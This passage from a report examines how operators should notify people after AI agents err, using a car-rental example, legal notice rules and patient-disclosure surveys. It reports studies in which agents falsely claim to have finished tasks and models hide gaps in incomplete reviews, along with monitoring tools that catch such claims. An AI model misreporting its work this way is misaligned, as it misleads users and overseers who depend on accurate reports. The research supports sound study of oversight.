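Kumar and colleagues measure the reliability of an agent's success claims by *claim precision*, the number of correct completion claims divided by all its completion claims. The stronger agent's claim precision is 80.7% (267 of 331), and the weaker agent's is 44.9% (96 of 214). The measure does not account for how many failures an agent admits.

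When the stronger agent claimed success, it was right 80.7% of the time, but it completed 80.3% of all tasks, so its claims added almost no information. The weaker agent completed 31.3% of tasks, and a claim of success from it raised the likelihood noticeably, to 44.9%. The stronger agent's claims were least reliable after long runs, falling from 88% correct when the run took ten steps or fewer to 41% when it took more than fifty.

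Kumar and colleagues conclude that greater capability removed the agent's willingness to report trouble, but they compared two agents that also differ in size, design and training, so their results can't establish that. Smyth and colleagues compared three Claude models and three GPT models of different strengths and found no effect of capability in either family. Once a review was incomplete, a stronger model was about as likely as a weaker one to hide the gap. More capable agents may still send fewer false reports, because they fail less often. But these results don't suggest that they are more likely to admit a failure when one occurs, and training that penalises admissions may be one reason.

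Smyth and colleagues also required six of the models to hand parts of the review to helper agents. The models covered more files, but they did not disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete, depending on the model.

### How far this applies to notices

Most of these studies measure whether an agent tells the truth when it says it finished a task. They don't test whether it can explain an error, say whom the error affected or judge whether anyone can undo it. The agents were writing to the person who set the task, and most of the tasks involved software.

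The results apply most directly when an agent carries out the reversal itself, because "I have restored the bookings" is then an ordinary claim of completion. They are much weaker evidence of how accurately an agent describes its original error. Nearly all the misreports in these studies make the work look better than it was, but an agent describing its error could instead be too pessimistic, as Replit's agent was.

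A second AI model with access to the records can catch many false claims before a notice goes out. Yang and colleagues built a checker, FaithDetector, that goes through a report claim by claim and looks for supporting evidence. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were in fact unfaithful. GPT-6 Astra, the model FaithDetector runs on, found only 60% when they simply asked it to look for unfaithful claims. FaithDetector still missed about one unfaithful claim in eight, which is acceptable for a second check but not for the only one. It is safer to take the facts in a notice from records that the agent didn't write, and to let a model help only with the wording.

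### Building a notice from the action log

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the records that developers and operators should keep so that investigators can find out why an agent caused harm. The activity log should hold all the agent's inputs and outputs, including instructions, web pages, written reasoning and actions, with times and identifiers. Operators should also record the state of any tool the agent used, such as the contents of a shopping cart, before, during and after the agent's work. A firm could also use these records to write a notice.

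The rental firm would start by comparing two copies of its booking table, one from just before the agent acted at 09:00 and one from just before the restoration at 09:50. The differences should include the 400 cancellations and some normal business, such as the new customer who took a freed car at 09:30. The firm can use the times and identifiers in the log to tell which changes the agent made.

The log alone would not be enough, because it records messages from other systems, which can be wrong. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes tests on altered websites, some of which confirmed a change that the site's server had never made. Six agents failed 70% of the 504 runs of this kind. A log of those runs would accurately record the false confirmation, but comparing the site's data before and after would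 show that nothing had changed.

Next, the firm lists the people involved. It gets 400 names from the changed bookings and may find others in the record of outgoing messages, such as a travel agent who received a client's cancellation. The 09:30 customer should also be on the list, because the restoration could take away her car. Ezell and colleagues recommend storing user identifiers in anonymised form to protect privacy during an investigation. An operator that wants to write to people therefore needs a secure key for turning the identifiers back into names and addresses, stored where the agent can't delete it.

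Then the firm checks the restoration, using a third copy of the table from after 09:50. Yin and colleagues score their agents with a two-part test that would work well here. Every required change must be present, and nothing else may have changed. If the task is to mark five invoice emails as read, an agent fails if it marks only four, or if it marks all five and an unrelated message. For the rental firm, all 400 bookings must be back with the same car, dates and price, and the 09:30 booking must still exist. The agent shouldn't decide whether the restoration passes, because on the altered websites, between 54% and 85% of the runs that agents declared finished had failed, depending on the agent.

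The firm writes to customers only after this check. If 397 bookings pass and three don't, 397 customers can receive a message such as "We cancelled your booking by mistake at 09:00 and restored it at 09:50. Your car, dates and price are the same as before. We don't yet know why this happened." Each of the first two sentences is based on a specific record, and the third is about what the firm hasn't yet established. The other three customers need a different message, and probably a phone call. Yang and colleagues similarly recommend that agents' work reports name the evidence for a claim and state what remains unchecked. They haven't tested whether this changes what readers do.

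Software can do most of this in minutes if the operator has set it up beforehand, but an operator may want to warn people sooner. CURA, Kumar and colleagues' system, monitors an agent's behaviour from outside and can raise a flag while the agent is still working. At one setting it caught 42% of failures, typically 31 steps before the end, and wrongly flagged 6.6% of successful runs. In their set of tasks, that was roughly 30 correct alarms and 19 false ones. Such a flag is a good reason to pause the agent and check the records, but a firm that wrote to customers at every flag would send many of them false warnings.

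### What the log leaves out

An action log covers only the systems that the operator can see. The rental firm's records show that it sent 400 cancellation emails. Its email software might estimate how many customers opened them, but it can't show who believed the message or passed it on to a travelling companion. Nine customers paid for other cars, but those payments are in other companies' records. The firm can therefore identify everyone whose booking changed, but not who lost money because of it. To find that out, it has to ask customers, for example by including a way to reply in the notice.

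Logs can also miss things that happened on the operator's side. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a web-browsing agent whose log consists of screenshots, which may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a website's data-collection policy in an earlier session. An operator relying on such a log could give an affected person the wrong answer about who had agreed to share their data.

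The reasons for an error are even harder to establish. Ezell and colleagues want operators to keep the agent's written reasoning because it can reveal a false assumption or a bad plan, but they caution that it doesn't always match the process that produced the action. If the rental agent wrote "these look like duplicates" before cancelling the bookings, the firm has a plausible explanation to investigate, but it shouldn't yet tell 400 customers that this was the cause.

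Finally, the log may no longer exist. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that Anthropic and OpenAI let some approved customers arrange to have nothing stored. Short retention protects the privacy of people whose data passes through an agent. But Anthropic's review in July 2026 found intrusions dating back to April, which an operator that deleted its logs after 30 days could not have reconstructed. Ezell and colleagues suggest storing records longer when errors are more likely or more serious, such as when an agent can make purchases from someone's account.

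## Legal texts: what existing rules require a notice to say

Hugging Face promised to contact affected parties directly "as required", so what its customers heard depended partly on the law. Lawmakers have written detailed rules on notices about data breaches, dangerous products, medical errors and disputed payments, but they did not have in mind an agent's mistake that somebody has already reversed. The rental firm could probably comply with all of these rules without writing to any of its 400 customers.

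The table compares five sets of rules. The GDPR is the EU's general data protection law, and the General Product Safety Regulation covers consumer goods sold in the EU. England's statutory duty of candour applies to health and care providers. The other two are California's data breach law and Regulation E, the US federal rule on electronic payments from consumers' accounts.

| Rule | Trigger | Whom to tell | Deadline | Required content |
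|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | The data protection authority | 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible | What happened, approximate numbers of people and records, a contact, likely consequences, measures taken |
| GDPR, Article 34 | A breach likely to put people at high risk | Those people | Without undue delay | The nature of the breach in plain language, a contact, likely consequences, measures taken |
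| California's breach law | An unauthorised person has acquired certain unencrypted personal data, or the business reasonably believes so | The residents concerned, and the attorney general if there are more than 500 | 30 days after discovery, with exceptions | Five set headings, from "What Happened" to "For More Information" |
| General Product Safety Regulation | A safety recall | Every affected consumer the company can identify, and the public if it cannot reach them all | Without undue delay | The product, the hazard, what to do, the remedy, a free phone number or online service |
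| Duty of candour | An unexpected incident in care that passes a harm threshold | The patient, or someone acting for them | As soon as reasonably practicable | A true account of the known facts, the next enquiries, an apology, a written follow-up |
| Regulation E, result of an investigation | A customer reports an error | The customer | Three business days after the investigation ends | The result, with written reasons if the bank finds no error |
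| Regulation E, withdrawal of a provisional credit | The bank takes the money back | The customer | When it takes the money back | The date and amount, and a promise to honour certain payments for five business days |

### Data breaches

Under the GDPR, a personal data breach is a security failure that exposes, destroys, loses or alters personal data. An agent that wrecks customer records can therefore cause a breach even if no outsider sees them. If the GDPR had covered the renters in the PocketOS case, PocketOS would have had to notify the rental firms, because it handled the data on their behalf. Each firm would then have had to judge the risk to its own renters. The law leaves that judgement to the company that deals with the customers, which is normally sensible, but these firms had lost their customer lists.

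The 72 hours run from when the organisation becomes aware of the breach. European guidance interprets this as being reasonably certain that a breach has occurred, and allows a short investigation first, so a flag at 09:10 would not by itself start the 72 hours. California's deadline also runs from discovery. An organisation could therefore delay either deadline by not reviewing its logs, though this might breach a separate GDPR duty to keep data secure.

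Article 33 lets an organisation supply information in phases if it doesn't have everything at once. A lawyer quoted by White & Case (2026), commenting on the Digital Omnibus, expects first reports to remain very general whatever the deadline, because companies need time to collect the details. The Digital Omnibus is a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. It would give organisations 96 hours to tell the authority about a breach, and would require a report only when the breach is likely to cause a high risk (Bright Defense, *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*, 2026). The 96-hour deadline would not apply to telling the people affected.

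The amendment is not yet law, so organisations must still follow the 72-hour rule. The member states agreed their position on October 21, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (2026) reports that negotiations between the institutions must wait until the European Parliament has settled its own position. In mid-November, the *Digitaler Omnibus* page of the German news site Netzpolitik still described the GDPR changes as planned.

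Article 34 of the GDPR, *Communication of a personal data breach to the data subject*, covers notices to the people themselves. DATUREX's *Art. 34 GDPR* summarises its three exceptions. An organisation need not write to people individually if it had protected the data, for example by encryption, if it has since removed the high risk, or if individual messages would take disproportionate effort. In the last case, it must make a public announcement or do something equally effective.

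The exception for later measures is the closest this law comes to a rule about reversals. Suppose an agent puts customers' home addresses in a public folder and the operator removes the file ten minutes later. If the access records show that nobody opened it, the operator has ended the risk and need not write to anyone. If three strangers downloaded the file, the risk remains even though the file is gone from the folder. The exception depends on what effects remain, not on whether the operator has restored its own system, and that seems the right test for agents' errors too.

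California's law has no such harm test. Once an unauthorised person has acquired the listed data, such as a name together with a Social Security number, the business must write to the person concerned, even if misuse seems unlikely. Since January 2026 the deadline has been 30 calendar days, though a business may take longer if the police need it to, or if it has to establish the scope of the breach and restore its systems. The notice must use five set headings. It opens with "What Happened" and ends with "For More Information", and the three headings in between cover the data exposed, the company's response and the steps a reader can take. These headings would suit a notice about an agent's error fairly well, although none covers what the company doesn't yet know.

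### Product recalls

The EU's product safety rules control wording more tightly than the others. A written recall notice must have the headline "Product safety recall". It must show a picture of the product, describe the hazard, tell consumers to stop using the product immediately, and explain how they can get a repair, a replacement or a refund. The Commission issued a template for these notices in 2024.

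The notice must also avoid anything that could make the risk seem smaller. The regulation's examples include "voluntary", "precautionary" and "in rare situations", and it also rules out saying that nobody has reported an accident, even if that is true. The lawmakers evidently thought a true reassurance could still persuade someone to keep using a dangerous heater. Researchers have since tested the effect of recall wording.

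The rental firm might want to use similar phrases. At 09:50 it could truthfully write that it had restored the bookings "as a precaution" and that no customer had reported a loss, even though 9 customers had already paid for other cars and hadn't complained yet. It would be better to leave both phrases out. But the ban shouldn't extend to every reassurance, because a recalled heater stays dangerous until its owner does something, whereas a restored booking requires nothing from most customers. "Your booking is back" is the most useful sentence in the notice, even though it also lowers the reader's sense of risk.

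Consumers get a remedy without having to prove the product injured them. The company must normally offer a choice between at least two of repair, replacement and refund. By contrast, the GDPR requires a breach notice to describe the measures the organisation has taken or proposes, but the notice doesn't have to offer money.

### Medical errors

England's duty of candour, in Regulation 20 of the rules for registered health and care providers, requires a representative of the provider to notify the patient in person, give all the facts the provider knows at that date, explain what further enquiries it will make, and apologise. The provider must then send a written version with the results of any further enquiries. This allows a hospital to notify the patient before it knows the cause. The rental firm could likewise send a second message once it had found the cause.

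An apology here means an expression of sorrow or regret. Under a separate English law, an apology isn't by itself an admission of negligence, so a provider can comply without conceding a lawsuit.

The duty applies only above a harm threshold, which differs somewhat between NHS bodies and other providers. For an NHS body, the incident must have been unintended or unexpected, and a health professional must reasonably believe that it resulted in, or could still result in, death, severe harm, moderate harm or prolonged psychological harm. Moderate harm is significant but not permanent, and requires a moderate increase in treatment, such as an unplanned return to surgery. Psychological harm counts as prolonged if the patient has experienced it, or is likely to, for at least 28 consecutive days.

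A near miss falls below this threshold. If a pharmacist notices a tenfold overdose before the nurse gives it, the statute doesn't oblige anyone to tell the patient. The regulators for doctors and nurses leave the decision to professional judgement. They recognise in their guidance that silence about a near miss can damage a patient's trust, but that some patients don't need to know and would find the news distressing.

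Near misses caused by agents may be far more common, since software can check and block thousands of actions a day. A duty to report every one to the person it might have affected would produce many messages that nobody could act on. The case for telling people is stronger when the check may have missed the same fault at other times, because they could look for damage in their own records.

### Payments

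Regulation E is the only rule in the table that requires a notice specifically about a reversal. Suppose a customer tells her bank that she believes a $300 transfer is wrong. The procedure is as follows.

1. The bank has 10 business days to investigate. If it needs longer, it can generally take up to 45 days, provided that it credits the $300 to her account in the meantime. In some cases the limits are longer.
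2. Within two business days of giving this provisional credit, the bank tells her the amount and the date. She can spend the money.
3. If the bank finds an error, it corrects it within one business day. In either case it reports the result within three business days of finishing.
4. If it finds no error, it must explain its findings in writing and tell her that she can ask for the documents it relied on.
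5. When it takes back the $300, it tells her the date and amount. For five business days after that notice it must honour cheques and pre-arranged payments that the $300 would have covered, without charging her for an overdraft.

The five-day period in the last step protects customers who have relied on the temporary credit. By the time the bank withdraws the credit, a customer may have written a rent cheque against it. The cheque would bounce if the bank corrected the balance without warning, so the bank has to cover such payments for those five days. An operator that reverses an agent's action could similarly protect people who have relied on that action. If the rental firm had to cancel the 09:30 customer's reservation to give a car back to its original renter, it could tell her first and keep a car available until she had made other plans.

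The scheme has one large gap as a model for agents' errors, because a bank has to start the procedure only when a customer complains, not when its own software detects a problem. This works for payments because customers receive statements they can check, but the rental firm's customers receive no statement that would show a booking had disappeared and been restored.

### What the EU AI Act adds

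The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) conclude that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but many won't be high-risk. They note that the duties for high-risk systems now start on December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system. A separate package, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed these duties and has been in force since July 27, 2026.

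| Duty under the AI Act | Owed to | In effect in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Make clear that a person is dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious (Article 50) | The person dealing with it | Yes, since August 2026 |
| Tell people that a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them (Article 26) | The people concerned | No |
| Explain, on request, the role a high-risk system played in a decision with serious effects (Article 86) | The person who asks | Not in practice, because it depends on the high-risk category |
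| Report serious incidents involving high-risk systems (Article 73) | Market surveillance authorities | Not in practice, for the same reason |
| Report serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models (Article 55) | The EU's AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Yes, since August 2025 |

None of these duties requires a company to tell a person that an AI system made a mistake about them, or that somebody has undone it. The detailed incident rules all concern reports to officials. Providers of high-risk systems will ordinarily have to report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, with shorter limits for deaths and for disruption of critical infrastructure. A serious incident also includes serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a lost booking would almost never qualify.

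The right to an explanation also has a practical weakness because a person has to ask for it. Someone who receives a rejection email and then a correction may not know that a system ranked the applicants. The duty to tell people about the system's role is meant to solve this, but an applicant who is told only that "we use AI in recruitment" won't learn that the system made a particular error.

If a recruitment agent sent 400 rejection emails by mistake and withdrew them 50 minutes later, the incident would be almost the same as the one at the rental firm, but the agent would fall in the high-risk category because it screens job applicants. From December 2027, the employer would have to tell applicants that it uses such a system and might have to explain any decision it did not reverse. The Act would still not specifically require the employer to tell applicants that it had rejected them by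 mistake.

### Finding everyone an agent has affected

Any duty to notify depends on knowing whom the action reached. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that a provider's first compliance task is to list all of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected persons. They think the agent's internal design matters much less, because the rules that apply depend on where the agent works, what it does to outside systems and whose rights are at stake.

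Their example of a customer-service agent shows how quickly such an inventory grows. The agent reads order histories, issues refunds, changes orders, opens support tickets and schedules calls. It connects to a customer database, a ticketing system, a payment service, an email or chat service and a collection of reference documents. In the EU it would normally fall under Article 50 and the GDPR, and possibly the Digital Services Act if it operates on an online platform. If the company later uses it in decisions about credit or insurance, it may become a high-risk system, although its software has hardly changed.

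An inventory written before launch can list kinds of people, such as "customers" and "suppliers", but after an error the operator needs names. The inventory may also miss people, because an agent chooses many of its steps as it works and may email someone nobody expected it to contact. Its behaviour can also change as it adapts. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose changes nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. As of early 2026, the AI Office had published no agent-specific guidance that might confirm or soften this strict reading of the law.

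Responsibility is also split between developers and operators. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the problem of many hands and argue that requiring the provider to disclose information doesn't solve it. In the rental example, only the model's developer could know about a fault that cancels bookings, while only the rental firm could know the names of the 400 customers.

When an organisation corrects false personal data at the person's request under Article 16 of the GDPR, Article 19 requires it to tell each recipient of the data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If a customer asked the rental firm to correct a booking record that it had also sent to her travel agent, the firm would have to tell the agent about the correction. But Article 19 does not seem to apply when a firm corrects its mistake before anybody asks.

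### When a customer's own agent makes a wrong payment

Customers can also give outside agents access to their bank accounts, and in late 2026 several large American banks changed their terms to deal with this. The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026) summarises reporting by Wired on the new terms at Wells Fargo, which took effect on November 24. If a customer gives an agent her login details or permission to make transactions, the bank treats the agent's actions as approved by her, even if the agent misunderstands her or exceeds its limits. The terms make an exception where consumer protection law requires one. The bank also says it has no duty to check whether an instruction is within the limits the customer set.

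JPMorgan Chase blocked outside agents that log in with customers' credentials, PNC restricted payments by unauthorised agents, and Bank of America warned customers not to share their login details. Citi, like Wells Fargo, treats an agent's transactions as approved. Citi may even treat a thief's transfer as authorised if the thief used credentials that an agent had leaked, according to *Banks warn customers* (Mark, 2026), a summary that links to a TechCrunch report.

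The outcome of the dispute depends on what Regulation E means by an *unauthorised* transfer. The rule limits a customer's loss from an unauthorised transfer to $50 if she reports a lost or stolen card or password within two business days, with higher limits for later reports. But if she voluntarily gives someone access and that person exceeds her instructions, she bears the whole loss until she tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. Backbase's *AI in banking* gives the example of a customer who lends a friend his card to buy a sandwich. The friend buys a Tesla instead, and the bank doesn't have to refund the customer.

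The banks want to treat an agent like the friend. However, the regulation refers to a "person", which it defines as a human being or an organisation, and an agent is neither. This may not help the customer much. If the company behind the agent counts as the person she gave access to, the sandwich rule applies. If the agent is only her software, she arguably made the transfer herself. The banks' position on ordinary mistakes by agents therefore looks fairly strong under the current wording.

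Their position on theft looks weaker. A thief who steals credentials from an agent has no authority from the customer, who gave them to the agent, not the thief. The official commentary on Regulation E doesn't let a bank increase a customer's liability because she was careless, even if she wrote her PIN on the card. The underlying statute also prevents customers from signing away its protections. Mark is right that it's unsettled whether the new terms can get around the regulation, since no court has decided the question, but Citi would have the harder case.

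The Korea Daily reports that PNC's chief executive, Bill Demchak, wants AI developers to bear responsibility for transactions that go wrong. He has an obvious interest in that answer, though it would put some of the cost on the companies best able to prevent the errors. Banks may also struggle to tell a customer from her agent. Pape (2026) reported in June, in *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, that speakers at an industry conference thought banks' fraud and identity checks were not built for software acting as the customer. PYMNTS reported in December, in *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026), that state regulators were examining whether banks were shifting losses unfairly onto customers.

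For now, it is unclear who would tell a customer about a wrong payment. The bank may see a valid instruction and have nothing to report. The agent's developer may not know the payment was wrong, and Regulation E's investigation procedure binds the bank, not the developer. The agent could tell her, but agents often report success when they have failed. A customer who believes "I've paid your rent" may not look at her statement for weeks, but she generally has 60 days after the bank sends the statement to report an error. The safest practice is to check the account itself and, as Mark notes the banks advise, to keep written proof when withdrawing an agent's access. Under the sandwich rule, the customer must send notice of that withdrawal to end her responsibility for what the agent does next.

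### What the rental firm owes its customers

Most of the rules in the table clearly don't apply to the 400 cancelled bookings. California's breach law doesn't apply because no unauthorised person acquired the data it lists. A booking isn't a consumer product, and the firm isn't a health care provider or a bank. The 9 customers who paid for other cars meant to make those payments, so their banks have no error to correct.

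The GDPR is less clear. The agent did alter personal data by accident, but lawyers could disagree about whether a badly judged cancellation by software with permission to cancel is a breach of *security*. If it is, the firm must keep an internal record of it and then assess the risk to each group:

- The 280 who noticed nothing had their bookings back within 50 minutes. The firm could reasonably find a risk unlikely and tell neither them nor the authority.
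- The 111 believe something false, which could cost them money if they act on it. That might justify a report to the authority, but it would rarely amount to the high risk that requires a message to the customers.
- The 9 have lost money. Financial loss is one of the harms the GDPR has in mind, but the price of a few days' car hire probably isn't a high risk either.

So these rules probably don't require notifying even the people who lost money. That could change if one of the 111 had booked a wheelchair-accessible van to get to hospital treatment, because a false cancellation could put her health at risk. But the firm's booking table may not show why she needed the van.

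General consumer law might fill part of the gap. In a 2015 case, the Hungarian cable company UPC had given a customer wrong information about his billing period, and he ended up paying two companies for overlapping service. The EU's Court of Justice held that this could be a misleading commercial practice even though it affected one person and UPC hadn't intended it. By that reasoning, 400 false cancellation emails could also be misleading. But the rule penalises the false statement and doesn't require a correction, so the firm has a good reason to write promptly but no guidance on what to write. The 9 might also claim the cost of the other cars under their contracts, but they would need to know that the firm had made a mistake. So far, the firm has only emailed them that their bookings no longer exist.

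### Why the rules have thresholds, and who applies them

Lawmakers use harm thresholds because notices take up readers' time and attention. According to European guidance on the GDPR, the higher bar for notifying individuals protects them from notification fatigue. A notice can also distress a recipient who can do nothing about it, which is part of the medical regulators' reasoning about near misses.

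The usual objection is that the party at fault judges the harm. Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) explains in *Communication of a personal data breach to the data subject* that the organisation responsible for the data must assess the risk itself and write to people if it finds the risk high. Writing to them may expose the organisation to embarrassment, refunds and lawsuits. Hospitals and AI providers are in much the same position.

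The GDPR partly guards against organisations underestimating the risk of a breach. They must report breaches that pose an ordinary risk to the authority, which can order them to notify the people affected if it thinks they have judged the risk too low. The Digital Omnibus would weaken this check by requiring reports to the authority only for high-risk breaches, the same threshold as for notices to individuals. An organisation that wrongly decided a breach was not high-risk would then tell nobody, and the authority would have to find out some other way. The EU's data protection regulators support the change and, Bright Defense reports, expect it to cut paperwork significantly without reducing protection. They presumably know how many of the reports they receive are trivial, but they are assuming that organisations will usually recognise a serious breach.

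Even an honest operator may be unable to judge whether an agent's error harmed anyone. A doctor can examine a patient for harm, but the rental firm's records don't show who lost money. The firm could easily conclude in good faith that nobody did, and that the error therefore falls below any harm threshold.

California's approach avoids much of this problem because it depends on what happened to the data, not on a forecast of harm. A similar rule for agents could require a correction whenever an agent has sent someone a false message that matters to them, such as a cancellation. The firm could then use its outgoing email records to identify whom to tell. But all 400 customers would get a second email, including those of the 280 who would never have opened the first.

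## Surveys and text analyses: what people want to know and what notices say

Lawmakers don't require notices for minor errors, partly to spare people messages they can't use. But many patients say in surveys that they want to hear about such errors, although the share varies a great deal with how researchers ask. Several US states publish data breach letters, which show what organisations write when they have to admit a failure.

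### What patients ask for

Thomas Gallagher and colleagues held 13 focus groups with 52 patients and 46 doctors from the St. Louis area, according to the University of Washington's *Doctors should consider providing more information to patients about medical errors* (2003). The groups discussed an invented case, summarised by AHRQ, the US government's health-care research agency. Someone misreads a doctor's handwritten order, and a diabetic patient gets an insulin overdose, spends time in intensive care and recovers.

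The patients wanted to know what had happened, why, what the hospital would do about the consequences and how it would prevent a repeat. They also wanted an apology. The doctors agreed that patients should hear about harmful errors, but they chose their words carefully and often avoided saying outright that there had been an error. They feared lawsuits, and some thought the news might harm the patient or weaken trust. Patients found an error more upsetting when they felt that a doctor was hiding something.

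Focus groups are good for finding out what people care about, but not how many people care about it. Heidari, Razaghi and Asghari (2018) telephoned random numbers in the Iranian city of Qom and interviewed 1,062 adults for *Public preferences and attitudes towards the disclosure of medical errors*. They described two errors. In the minor one, a doctor prescribes too much insulin and the patient faints, but recovers within an hour on a sugar drip. In the major one, the wrong drug sends the patient into shock and then to intensive care for a few extra days. Of the respondents, 90.6% wanted the doctor to disclose the minor error and 99.5% the major one.

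The minor error is a fair match for a reversed action with a remaining effect, because somebody corrected it quickly but the patient still had a bad hour. It is a poorer match for the 280 rental customers who noticed nothing, because the patient fainted and so already knew that something had gone wrong.

Heidari and colleagues also asked what a disclosure should contain. The last column of the table below shows how the answers apply to the rental firm at 09:50, just after it restored the 400 bookings.

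| Content | Share who wanted it | Could the rental firm provide it at 09:50? |
|---|---|---|
| Measures to prevent further errors | 99.7% | Only a stopgap, such as pausing the agent |
| The cause | 98.1% | Probably not for some days |
| Exactly what happened | 93.1% | Yes, once it has checked the records |
| Compensation for injury | 70.2% | It could explain how to claim |
| Regret and an apology | 67.2% | Yes |

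The firm will learn the two most popular items last, so they belong in a follow-up message like the one the duty of candour requires.

People also want to hear about errors quickly. Hobgood, Peck and colleagues (2002), in *Medical errors*, surveyed 258 patients and relatives in an emergency department and found that 76% wanted to know about any error immediately and 88% wanted to know its full extent. A hospital often can't do both in one conversation, because establishing the extent may take days.

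A doctor who admits an error might still lose the patient. In Qom, 48.8% of respondents said they would change doctors after an error, and 36.4% said they would stay. But fewer expected to take legal action if the doctor responsible told them about the error (10.7%) than if they learned of it from another doctor (24.2%). These are predictions about imaginary errors, so they are a weak guide to how many patients would really leave or sue.

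### Errors that did no harm

The closest medical parallel to a fully reversed action is a near miss, such as a drug error that a pharmacist catches before it reaches the patient. The match isn't exact, because the 400 bookings were missing for 50 minutes. People might therefore care somewhat more about a reversal than about a near miss.

Gallagher's groups also discussed a version of the insulin case in which a nurse notices the mistake before giving the dose. According to AHRQ, patients had mixed feelings about whether they would want to know. Most doctors thought telling patients would be impractical and would reduce their trust.

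The most detailed figures come from Riyadh, where Hammami, Attalah and Al Qadire (2010), in *Which medical error to disclose to patients and by whom?*, surveyed 902 people in hospital waiting areas. Each person chose the least serious error they would want to hear about:

- 35.5% wanted to hear about every error, including a wrong prescription that the pharmacist never dispensed.
- 22.7% wanted to hear about errors that did at least minor harm, such as an unnecessary blood test.
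- 15.9% set the limit at moderate harm and 21.4% at major harm.
- 4.5% did not want to hear about any error.

If rental customers felt the same way, about 100 of the 280 would welcome a message and the other 180 would find it unwelcome or unnecessary. Sending no message would suit the 180 but disappoint the 100. Hammami and colleagues conclude that a single policy is likely to leave some patients dissatisfied.

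They also report that 88% to 92% of patients in earlier studies wanted to hear about near misses. Culture may account for some of the gap between 35.5% and 90%, as may the wording of the questions. Before people in Riyadh answered, the researchers told them that doctors may keep quiet because they think disclosure is useless, and that some patients don't wish to know. That introduction makes it easier to admit that one would rather not hear. The earlier range may also mix different questions. One of its two sources is the emergency-department survey by Hobgood and colleagues, who describe their 88% as the share wanting to know an error's full extent.

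The Riyadh and Qom results differ in a similar way. In Riyadh, 58.2% wanted to hear about errors that did minor harm, compared with 90.6% in Qom. Part of the gap may be because Qom's example was fainting, which is worse than Riyadh's unnecessary blood test, and because people in Qom only had to answer yes or no. The Qom sample was also 74% women, and in Riyadh more women than men wanted to hear about near misses (44% compared with 26%).

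Interviews better show why someone might want to know about a harmless error. For *Perceptions of the general public and physicians regarding open disclosure in Korea*, Ock, Kim and colleagues (2016) interviewed 18 laypeople and 16 doctors. They defined a near miss as any error that did no harm. This includes errors that reached the patient, so it is closer to a restored booking. Most of the laypeople wanted to know about such errors, and most of the doctors opposed telling them. One woman who had been in this situation first wondered whether disclosure was necessary when nothing had happened. She decided it was, because she would need the facts if symptoms appeared later or she made a complaint.

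A rental customer could want to know about an error for the same reason. If the restoration brought back her car but not the child seat she had ordered, knowing about the error would help her understand why. Still, the Korean study probably overstates how common this view is, because a polling company recruited many of the laypeople for their interest in medical accidents.

Parents interviewed in a study differed about telling parents of near misses, according to *Parent preferences for medical error disclosure* (2017), a summary on PSNet, AHRQ's patient-safety site. But in a larger survey that PSNet also summarises, parents wanted full disclosure of both errors and near misses affecting their children.

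Professionals are much less divided. PSNet (2022) reports that only 7% of trainee children's doctors at one American centre agreed with disclosing a near miss. *The views and experiences of patients and health‐care professionals on the disclosure*, a review of interview studies, found that clinicians assumed patients would rather not hear about errors they hadn't noticed. One clinician said, "My job is to relieve anxiety, not to create it." This concern may be sincere, but staying silent also spares the clinician an awkward conversation.

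There are reasonable arguments for and against telling patients about a near miss. Hammami and colleagues note that the news can alert patients to an error they should watch for and reassure them that the hospital's checks work. It can also cause anger and suspicion with no practical benefit. They add that airlines don't tell passengers about every maintenance mistake that someone corrected before take-off, and they doubt that it is fair to expect more of doctors. The comparison fits an agent's errors that a check blocks before they take effect, but it fits the 280 less well because each of them has a false cancellation email from the firm.

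### What breach letters contain

*You 'Might' Be Affected* (Zou, Danino and colleagues, 2019) analysed the notices that companies send after losing personal data. The researchers downloaded all 548 notices that Maryland's attorney general had published for the first half of 2018, removed duplicates and files without a consumer notice, and randomly selected 161 of the remaining 326. Nearly all had been sent by post. They used software to measure how hard the notices were to read, and coded their structure, their descriptions of risk and the steps they recommended.

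The median letter had 1,575 words and would take a typical adult over six minutes to read. The median Flesch score was 46.7 on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher scores mean easier text. Nearly all the letters (97%) scored as "fairly difficult" or "difficult". At least half required the reading ability of a 15- or 16-year-old, while experts recommend writing for readers about one to three school years younger.

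The Flesch formula uses only the length of words and sentences, so an evasive letter that says "Your data may be affected" can still score well. Zou and colleagues therefore looked separately for hedging words such as "may" and "likely", and found them in 112 letters (70%). Only 22 letters (14%) stated clearly that the incident had exposed the recipient's data.

One company wrote to customers about "a data security incident that may have affected your payment card information". "May" could mean that the company doesn't know whether an intruder reached the system holding the card number, or only that it doesn't know whether the intruder copied the number. If only the copying is in doubt, the company could have written: "An intruder got into our payment system. Your card number was in it. We don't know whether the intruder copied the number."

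The plain version is no more certain than the original, but it makes clear what is uncertain. Zou and colleagues treat hedges as a way to play down risk, and many probably are. But they couldn't tell which hedges expressed honest doubt, because they had the companies' letters and not their investigation files. The rental firm has less excuse to hedge, because its records show exactly which bookings the agent cancelled. Telling those customers "your booking may have been affected" would be needlessly vague.

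In 64 letters (40%), the company said it had no evidence of misuse. This could be true because nobody had looked, or because a thief was waiting to misuse the data. The statement is much like the reassurance that EU law bans from recall notices.

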